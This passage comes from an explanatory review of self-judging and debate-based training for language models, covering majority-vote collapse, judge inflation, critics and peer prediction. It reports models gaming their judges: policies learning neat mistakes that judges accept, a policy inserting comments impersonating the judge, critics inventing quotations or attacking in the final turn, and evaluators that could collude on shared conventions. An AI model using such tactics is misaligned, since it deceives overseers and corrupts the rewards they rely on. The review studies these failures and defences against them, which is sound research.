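Here u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is how strongly v affects each one. The shared part could be a habit such as preferring short answers or one particular number. With N problems and a learning rate η, each log-odds changes at the rate

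(η/N) × F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The first term is the sharpening that comes from training on the problem itself. It shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared part.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, all equally strongly. Their pushes on v cancel, so v doesn't change at first. Then chance in the sampling shifts all the problems slightly towards +. The problems that leaned towards + now lean more strongly and push harder on v, while the rest lean less strongly and push less. The net push is now towards +, which shifts all the problems further in that direction.

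This feedback works only while the problems are undecided. F grows with certainty until the majority answer has a probability of about 79%, then shrinks. Past that point, the same shift weakens the push from the + side and strengthens the push from the − side, so the shift fades.

Each problem's own sharpening eventually takes it past 79%, where the shared shift can no longer grow. With twice as many problems, this takes twice as long, so the shift has twice as long to grow. If the shift reverses the minority before the problems pass 79%, every problem ends up with the same answer. The majority-vote reward then goes to 1, and accuracy falls to the share of problems for which that answer is right.

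Ding's estimate of the number of problems at which this happens is

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F\*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, a is the log-odds of each problem's majority answer at the start, and F\* is the largest value of F, about 0.096. In words, it takes more problems to cause a collapse if the chance shift is small, the problems are weakly linked, and the model is fairly certain to begin with.

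Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. The critical number is then about 900 if the majority answer to each problem starts at 62%, and about 8,000 if it starts at 73%. Doubling λ divides both numbers by four. In the model, problems that all start above 79% never collapse this way, however many there are. This could be one reason the mathematics-specialised model did not collapse, although nobody has tested that.

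In simulations of the model, Ding found the predicted sharp transition, and the critical number depended on λ roughly as in the formula. Ding also used majority-vote rewards to train a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The network didn't collapse when Ding removed the shared direction, but it did when Ding restored that direction. Collapse also increased with the number of problems and with the network's initial uncertainty.

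These tests support the mechanism more than the formula. Ding's predictions for the Transformer, based on its state before training, ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. They were no more accurate than a rule that always predicts collapse. The model uses a single fixed λ, which leaves out how the links between problems changed during training.

Links between problems can also protect against collapse. If becoming more certain about one problem makes the model more certain of its own answers to others, those other problems leave the undecided range sooner, and beyond some point adding problems may no longer increase the risk of collapse. He and colleagues saw a benefit of such links in a different experiment, where they trained a model on six problems, one at a time, with rewards that mostly favoured wrong answers. The model's answers to two problems outside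 the training set still changed from wrong to right.

No one has measured λ or δ in a large language model, so developers can't yet use the formula to determine whether a particular dataset is too big. The formula offers an explanation for the difference between 128 and 512 problems, but those numbers don't follow from it.

### How much of this applies to discussion?

The sharpening argument doesn't apply directly to CoMAS, because CoMAS doesn't reward solutions for being popular. It applies much better to the version without a scorer, which rewards evaluators for matching one another.

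That version may be even more vulnerable than majority voting, because an evaluator can approve any solution from the start, while a model has to learn to answer 0 to questions about sucrose and wheels. General leniency is a shared direction in Ding's sense, because it moves the verdict on every problem the same way. Ding's critical number also depends on the problems starting out evenly balanced. If evaluators already approve most solutions, training pushes towards approval on average from the first step, without a chance shift having to grow first. Training on fewer problems might then give no protection. This is an extrapolation from Ding's equations, and Xue and colleagues report no test with different numbers of problems.

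In the full method, scorers also share their habits across problems, so they could drift towards general leniency or strictness. But their reward doesn't depend on the score they give, so the drift isn't directly amplified as it is in majority voting.

The CoMAS run may also have been too short to reveal a slow collapse. It lasted about 31 steps, while the collapses that Rahman and He describe came after roughly 500 and 1,000 steps, respectively. Steps were similar in size in CoMAS and in the work of Rahman and colleagues, with about 384 outputs per CoMAS agent and 512 per model that Rahman and colleagues trained. Majority-vote training would probably also have looked healthy at step 31.

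## How does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Training on a judge's verdicts reinforces the mistakes the judge misses and discourages the ones it catches. After enough training, the judge marks most of the policy's remaining mistakes as correct, even if the judge hasn't changed. Zhou measured this in a single-author preprint from July 2026, using a model that judged its own answers. Unlike the solvers in CoMAS, that model had no critic, and experiments that add a critic have had mixed results.

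### A model that marks its own work

The model was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the questions were GSM8K word problems. Zhou turned off the model's thinking mode and had it return only a final answer and a trace of its working. It solved 20.9% of the test problems, leaving many wrong answers that a judge could accept.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then read each answer and its trace, without a reference answer, and scored the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Accepted and rejected answers to the same question formed pairs, and DPO made the accepted ones more likely.

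The main experiment ran for two rounds, with three random seeds. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between them grew from about 51 points to 73.5, so most of it existed before training. But the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and it lost most of that ability during training. In one of the three runs, it accepted 65.1% of wrong answers before training and 90.6% after, while accepting about 96% of correct answers both times. Its discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

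Longer training didn't correct the problem. On 128 test questions, the pass rate stayed near 90% over five rounds and accuracy changed by an average of 2.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

In Zhou's test, the policy's wrong answers became more convincing to a frozen copy of the original judge. On the 128 questions, the frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. With larger models, it rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The policy made about as many mistakes as before. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training had a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so added length doesn't explain why they were more convincing.

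In another control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with a check against the published answer and kept the algorithm and data the same. The gap then moved by less than 1 point, so DPO alone doesn't cause the inflation. However, accuracy rose by only 3 points. Even with perfect rewards, a model that couldn't reason at length had little to learn from these questions. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that the judge's reward held the model back, but there is much stronger evidence that it made the mistakes more convincing.

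### How selection favours convincing mistakes

A judge with a discrimination of 0.31 should push a policy slightly towards correct answers, but most of the push was not in that direction. The published rates imply that about 72% of the answers the judge accepted before training were wrong, as were 97% of those it rejected. If one picked an accepted and a rejected answer at random, both would be wrong about 70% of the time, and such a pair can only teach the policy which kind of mistake the judge accepts.

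Suppose that half of a policy's mistakes are careless and half are neat, and that the judge accepts 40% of the careless ones and 90% of the neat ones. The judge's false-positive rate is then 65%. If the policy learns to reproduce only the mistakes that the judge accepted, 69% of its mistakes will be neat after one round, 84% after two and 92% after three. The false-positive rate rises to 75%, 82% and 86%, and approaches 90% as the careless mistakes disappear. This can happen without any change in the judge's standard or any intent to deceive. Similarly, the typing errors that remain after a spell-check are mostly real words, such as "form" for "from".

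Selecting among a model's answers can make wrong answers more convincing without changing any weights. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the share the model approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the unit tests. When the model picked its favourite of the 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

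Feedback alone can also inflate a judge's scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found this with college application essays. A GPT-3.5 judge gave comments and scores, and a GPT-3.5 author used them to rewrite each essay five times. The judge's scores rose well above those of human annotators, who thought the last rewrite had made the essays worse. The inflation was milder with GPT-4 in both roles.

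Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't fully explain the inflation, because another copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the humans' when it saw one essay at a time without the earlier exchange. The inflation was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but the difference from human scores was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. CoMAS solvers see the recent discussion but scorers don't, which may partly protect against this kind of inflation, though not against selection.

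### Why other judges accept the same mistakes

If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge would still catch its mistakes. Zhou tested this by giving the answers from before and after training to four other models and to a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which accepted an answer only if all three did. The table shows one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before (%) | Wrong answers accepted, after (%) | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
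|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Panel of three | 43.8 | 55.2 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B had supplied the reward. The panel accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run, the mildest of the three, and an average of 65% across all three runs.

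Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose by 9 points, less than the other models' did, but its acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%. Slightly more than half of its drop in discrimination therefore came from rejecting more correct answers, which more convincing mistakes don't explain.

Zhou explains the shared failures with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, but the judges otherwise decide independently. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of neat mistakes and 40% of careless ones, and half the mistakes are neat. Each judge then accepts 65% of all mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept the same mistake 27% of the time. In the model, all three accept 73% of the neat mistakes and 6% of the careless ones, or about 40% overall. Once training has removed the careless mistakes, all three accept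 73% of those that remain.

Changing the voting rule doesn't prevent this. Under any rule where an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, a more plausible mistake is at least as likely to pass as a less plausible one.

The argument depends on all the judges ranking mistakes on the same scale of plausibility. A judge on the panel that redid the arithmetic would veto a neat mistake as readily as a careless one. A judge fooled by different things from the others would also help. After training, the real judges' verdicts on wrong answers are only partly correlated (0.29 to 0.38).

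After training, the overlap between the three judges' verdicts explained little of the panel's failure. If their verdicts had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training instead of 44%, and 47% after training instead of 55%. Qwen3-4B and Gemma each accepted more than 90% after training, so they caught very few of the wrong answers that Llama missed. The bigger problem was that training against one judge also led the others to accept more of the policy's wrong answers.

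With the panel's verdict as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used to compute that reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers after training, up from 56%.

### Where the effect is smaller

When Zhou let the models reason step by step, their accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy started at 89% and the gap was −4 points, so the judge slightly underrated the answers.

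High accuracy limits the size of the gap, so these small gaps aren't evidence that the judge was good. In one run with step-by-step reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. That matters less when the model is usually right, but the same judge could do more harm on harder questions.

The drift also depends on how strict the judge is at the start. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as both policy and judge, initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's training had fewer accepted mistakes to reinforce, and its drift was weaker. Chance also affects the outcome. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

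The judge in the main experiment also had little room to check answers, because Zhou limited its output to 256 tokens. The same model, Qwen3-4B, solves 93% of these problems when it works them out itself, and it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) showed that the wording of the judge's instructions can determine whether self-judging works. It used the Countdown puzzle, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B judged the policy's solutions under four different instructions. The judge saw only the text inside the answer tags, to keep the policy from swaying it with commentary.

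Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under all four instructions. Later, under the three less explicit instructions, the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from a formal verifier's. Under the most explicit instruction, the two rewards stayed close, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when trained on the verifier's reward.

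This is good evidence that self-judging can work when the judge has a simple procedure to follow. But Simonds and colleagues arrived at the best instruction by repeatedly revising it to reduce false positives, and they needed the verifier to find out which instructions failed. To a developer without a verifier, all four judges would have looked reliable at the start.

They also found that a judge can make mistakes regularly without ruining the training. On a set of simple integration problems, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly accepted about 10% of solutions and wrongly rejected about 10%, and the policy still improved, although false positives gradually became more common. GPT-4o was less sensitive to the wording and harder to fool. Size alone isn't reliable protection, though, since a judge more than three times as large as the policy also missed the mistakes in Zhou's experiment.

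### What a critic changes

A CoMAS evaluator could point out the neat mistakes that a scorer would otherwise miss, or it could persuade the scorer with false objections.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a critic to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the policy also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge gave its verdict. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share, much as in CoMAS.

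Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts grew less correlated with the truth. The policy inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, a cruder method than making neat arithmetic mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Such tricks work on almost any question, which may be why the judge's rewards carried over to new questions better than rewards from an answer key did.

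With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer key, and then held steady. Slower training may explain some of that steadiness, because the version with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training explains the higher peak less easily, though the difference is only 2 points between a handful of runs.

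The critic needed a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early experiments without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that training produces a critic that fools the judge by default, unless something restrains it. Instructing the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions didn't restrain it, and late in training it rarely conceded anything. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved the weak judge's verdicts.

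Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve competition problems and criticise solutions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a version with more turns, it first agreed that the solution was correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, the opposite of the error in Zhou's experiment.

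The solver's accuracy still rose, and it rose more with this judge than in training without a critic. That can happen if the judge, like the harsh one in the earlier example, still rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones. These results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues caution that they put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison prompts.

It isn't clear whether the critic has to train as well. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) used selection among many samples as a low-compute substitute for training, on 28 questions. On programming questions, selecting the solutions a judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary training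 runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection can only choose among solutions the policy already writes, while a policy in long training can learn new ways to get past a fixed critic.

To help the judge, a critic also has to be better than the judge at recognising correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. In the three pairs where the critic was better at this, its arguments reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge and made no measurable difference. When given a critique, the judge also checked the answers less often and tended to repeat the critic's assessment instead of testing it.

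CoMAS starts in the less favourable position because its evaluators and scorers are copies of the same model. In its audit, the agents rejected more correct solutions later in training rather than accepting more wrong ones, which is closer to the results of Wells and colleagues than to Zhou's. Reading the late evaluations of correct solutions could show whether the evaluators had learned to make false objections sound convincing.

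## Can discussion reveal a truth the agents did not already hold?

Discussion can lead agents to a correct answer that none of them gave at first, provided something in the exchange depends on which answer is correct. If the agents only compare answers and adjust to one another, they end up no closer to the truth on average. Likewise, in the CoMAS reward, an evaluator's criticism can improve a score only if it gives the scorer information about correctness.

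### What talk can add

A critic may succeed where a solver fails because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand can take many trial divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. An agent that can't find the factors can still reject a wrong pair.

Agents may also know different things. Suppose a question has four options, and one agent can rule out A and B while another can rule out C. Neither can answer alone, but if they exchange reasons, only D remains. A vote on their first guesses could miss D, because the first agent might guess C and the second might guess A.

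Criticism can also bring out knowledge missing from a first answer. In the copper-wire discussion, a solver used the right radius after an evaluator pointed out an earlier mistake in converting units. The model could presumably already do the conversion.

An evaluator that shares the solver's mistake will confirm the wrong answer, and an agent may drop a correct answer because the others disagree. Discussion raises accuracy only if it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

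### Why comparing answers changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue mathematically in *Debate or Vote* that these two effects cancel. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. In each round, every agent sees the others' latest answers and adds one to the matching tally for each of them and for its own.

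The basic version assumes that all agents start with the same tallies and see everyone's answers. It also assumes that every answer adds the same amount, regardless of whether it is right or how good the reasons for it are.

Suppose three agents each start with a tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each gives the correct answer a 60% probability. After one round, each agent's tally totals 8.

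| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |

Some discussions go well and others badly, but the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, the same as before the discussion. This makes the belief a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far.

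Voting does help in this example. A majority of the three first answers is correct 64.8% of the time. If the agents vote again after one round of discussion, the majority is correct slightly less often, 64.2% of the time, because a bad first round misleads all three agents at once.

Choi and colleagues point out that the martingale property can fail for an individual agent if agents see only some of the others. If the agents all start with the same tallies, though, the average still stays at 60%, because each agent's expected new belief is a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs, which all started at 60%.

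When agents differ in knowledge, discussion can raise or lower their average accuracy. Suppose one agent gives the correct answer 90% of the time and the other two give it 30% of the time, for an average of 50%. If their tallies all have the same total, the average stays at 50%. If the well-informed agent's tally totals 10 and the others' total 2 each, one round raises the average to about 55%, because the well-informed agent is harder to sway. If the well-informed agent's tally totals 2 and the others' total 10 each, the average falls to about 45%. So in this model, sharing answers helps if the agents who know more also hold their views more firmly.

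Right and wrong answers no longer count equally when a critic can tell them apart. Suppose the three agents from the earlier example, which start at 60%, each check every answer before adding it to the tally. If they accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the average belief rises to about 64% in one round. If they accept 70% of both, it stays at 60%. The improvement depends on how well the agents tell correct answers from wrong ones, as it did for the judges described earlier.

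### What happened in real debates

To test the argument, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the first answers with votes after several rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent saw all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
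| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting without debate did best for both models. For Qwen, its advantage over two rounds of debate came entirely from a set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%.

The theory predicts that the agents' average accuracy should stay flat as they debate. Accuracy mostly did stay flat, but on formal logic questions the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth. The published round-by-round results also seem to start after the agents have seen one another's answers once, which leaves out some of the largest changes. A single Qwen agent solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% after the first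 round. On GSM8K word problems, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. The theory explains why debate might not help, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell this much.

Conformity may be part of the explanation. Choi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debating agents sometimes abandoned correct answers, and groups often settled on the majority opinion even when it was a common misconception. We can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether that happened here.

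The way a program extracts the agents' answers can also change whether debate beats voting. With an extraction method from earlier research, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answers in a standard format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may therefore reflect failures to extract answers.

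They also tried a version of debate in which an agent keeps a correct answer once it has given one. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. This version needs an answer key, and it would help even if the agents ignored one another, because each round gives an agent with a wrong answer another try. Two versions without a key made agents favour the previous round's majority answer. Both did better than ordinary debate on average, but neither reached the 76.9% accuracy of a simple vote.

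None of these agents had training in debate. The trained critic in the Google DeepMind experiment did help its judge, which fits the example above, where discussion helps when someone can check.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

An agent is less able to catch its partner's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on two public collections of multiple-choice results. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in one collection, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, which covers 349 models and questions with more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

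Suppose a solver gets a question wrong and its evaluator would have got it wrong too. At the 60% rate, their wrong answers will usually match, so an evaluator that compares the solution with its own answer will not object. Otherwise it will object, but it will prefer a different wrong answer.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but models from different companies shared mistakes too. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

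Raw agreement can be misleading, since two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A standard measure of similarity corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the models' probabilities for each option.

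Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because the more similar models were also more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

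Differences between models can be useful, though. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two differed more. This suggests that a weaker model can pass on something the stronger one lacks, although the tasks may also have differed in other ways. They also found that leading models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve, so it may become harder to find models that differ enough to help each other.

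### Identical and mixed agents in CoMAS

Telling agents to play different roles gives them less variety than training them differently does. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to play roles such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. On GSM8K, voting still beat the best debate, 93.7% to 89.0%. With medical roles and medical questions, debate did slightly better than voting, 84.2% to 82.4%.

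Xue and colleagues tested a more substantial difference by training two CoMAS teams, one with two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one pairing that model with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows average gains over the untrained Qwen model on the seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Test setting | Identical pair | Mixed pair | Benchmarks where the mixed pair did better |
|---|---|---|---|
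| Direct use | 0.32 | 2.21 | 6 of 7 |
| Voting | 0.86 | 2.78 | 7 of 7 |
| AutoGen | 9.75 | 6.64 | none, with one tie |
| Debate | 1.17 | 2.13 | 6 of 7 |

Mixed agents outperformed identical ones in three settings but not in AutoGen, although Xue and colleagues write that they did so consistently. The AutoGen gains probably come mostly from learning to handle that kind of conversation, so practice with a copy of the same model may have been better preparation.

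Outside AutoGen, the mixed pair also gained more than the team of four identical agents, even though two agents generate only a quarter as many interaction samples in training, by the published count. Adding a different partner seems to have helped more than adding two extra copies, but the evidence is only one reported team of each kind.

It isn't clear what the Llama partner contributed. Each agent trains only on its own outputs, so the Qwen agent couldn't learn directly from Llama's text. But Qwen could still read a better idea in the discussion, use it in its own solution and earn a reward for it. Llama's scores may also have been more accurate because its mistakes overlapped less with Qwen's. An audit of precision and recall for the mixed pair would help separate these explanations, but the published audit doesn't include a mixed pair.

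### Paying for information instead of agreement

Evaluators rewarded for matching one another can earn the maximum by approving everything. Peer prediction, a method economists developed to obtain honest reports that nobody can check, removes this particular incentive. It rewards an agent according to how much its report helps predict another agent's report.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the method to language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer both with and without reading the source's. The source then earns

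log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The score is positive if reading the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. It averages over all targets and experts and uses no answer key.

Suppose two evaluators, a source and a target, judge a set of solutions, half of which are correct. Each evaluator is independently right 80% of the time, so their verdicts match 68% of the time. An expert that knows these rates gives each possible target verdict a probability of 50% before reading the source's verdict. After reading it, the expert gives a matching verdict 68%. The source earns ln(0.68/0.5), or about 0.31, for a match and ln(0.32/0.5), or about −0.45, for a mismatch, which averages +0.066. If both evaluators approve everything, the expert can predict the target's verdict without reading the source's, so the source earns 0.

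However, the evaluators could swap the two words, writing "wrong" for solutions they think are correct and "correct" for the rest. An expert that has learned this habit can predict the target just as well, so the average is still 0.066. The score measures mutual information, or how much one report reveals about another, which doesn't depend on what the words mean. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by analyzing the reports alone, but they could by checking a few answers against ground truth.

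Evaluators can even receive a higher reward for following a shared convention than for judging honestly. If half the solutions are long, and both evaluators approve the long ones and reject the short ones, their verdicts always match. Each then receives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is ten times the reward for judging honestly, even if length has nothing to do with correctness.

### What the theorems cover

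Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how the answers are related. In the proof, everyone else is honest and one participant replaces its true answer with something computed from it. The expert's predictions are then no better on average, and usually worse, so the participant can't gain.

The proof assumes that everyone else stays honest, so it covers a lone deceiver but not a group that changes strategy together. Qiu and colleagues also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward than honesty does, but they consider only strategies in which each participant transforms its own private answer. Swapping the two words is one such strategy, and it earns exactly the same reward as honesty. The result doesn't cover judging by length, because the evaluators then base their reports on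 something other than their private verdicts on correctness. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't address collusion.

A second theorem doesn't require identical beliefs. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, and if their beliefs come from the same distribution and don't differ too much. With four possible answers, a combined bound of 1 on how far beliefs vary, a tolerance of 0.1 in the reward and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 720 participants and 720 experts. This is a sufficient condition, so fewer may be enough, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert.

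### What peer prediction did in practice

Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructing one, two or three of them to give convincing false answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The deceivers had separate instructions and no agreed strategy, so a group that had learned to coordinate would be a harder test.

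Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weaker expert did better because it relies more on the source. A capable expert can often work out the target's answer for itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A false answer harms a weak expert's predictions more, and so reduces the source's reward more.

The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness also varied with the size of the expert. It was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion, and −0.16 with 7 billion, so with the two larger experts, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than correct ones. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain why some are negative. They recommend choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers,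 which makes the method depend on ground truth again.

The training experiment started with a Llama model that had been made less truthful by training on 50,000 deceptive answers. The model was then trained with DPO on 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers, chosen using peer prediction scores. With an expert of only 135 million parameters, it regained most of the accuracy it had lost, and more than it regained with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

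The model could answer many of these questions correctly before the deceptive training, so the reward may mainly have led it to give those correct answers again. When Qiu and colleagues gave a Llama model the same peer prediction training without first teaching it to deceive, its accuracy hardly changed.

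## Which changes keep the reward tied to correctness?

A reward stays tied to correctness if part of it depends on something other than the agents' opinions, or if the judge can solve the problem and must do so before giving a verdict. Other changes to training can delay a collapse or limit the damage, but most don't make the reward more reliable.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge that reads a finished solution can approve it without working on the problem. Zhou tried two ways to prevent this, with Qwen3-4B judging answers from a policy that had already trained on its verdicts. In one, the judge was told to solve the word problem before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In the other, the judge had to write down its own final answer first, and the policy's answer passed only if the two matched. The judge then accepted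 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer.

The change also raised Llama-3.1-8B's discrimination as a judge from 0.08 to 0.91. Completely hiding the policy's answer made little further difference. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the policy's training.

Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge, and that having the judge commit to its own answer first prevents this. Longer output may also have helped. The ordinary judge had to keep its output short, whereas the judge that solved the problems first could reason step by step for up to 2,048 tokens when Zhou repeated the training with Gemma as the policy.

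The verdicts also stayed accurate when a policy trained on them. Zhou rewarded a policy for matching a judge that had solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy barely changed, but it had improved little even when rewarded using the published answers.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

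The judge's own error rate limits how many wrong answers it can accept. Suppose the judge works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match. If the policy's answer is wrong, a match means that the judge's answer is wrong too. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ judge's error rate on the questions that the policy got wrong

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so an independent judge of that ability could accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. A judge that accepts 71.9% of them can't be solving the problems independently and comparing results, whatever its instructions are. A developer can use this bound to test a judge, but needs some known answers to measure how often the judge solves problems correctly and how often it accepts wrong answers.

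The false-positive rate is usually below the bound, because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy and not just any mistake. Let q be the share of questions that the judge solves, and m the chance that its answer matches the policy's when both are wrong. If the judge does equally well on the questions that the policy gets right and wrong, then

- true-positive rate = q
- false-positive rate = (1 − q)m
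- discrimination = q − (1 − q)m

Zhou's figures imply that m was about 17%. The judge made so few mistakes that its discrimination would have been 0.86 even if every one of them had matched the policy's.

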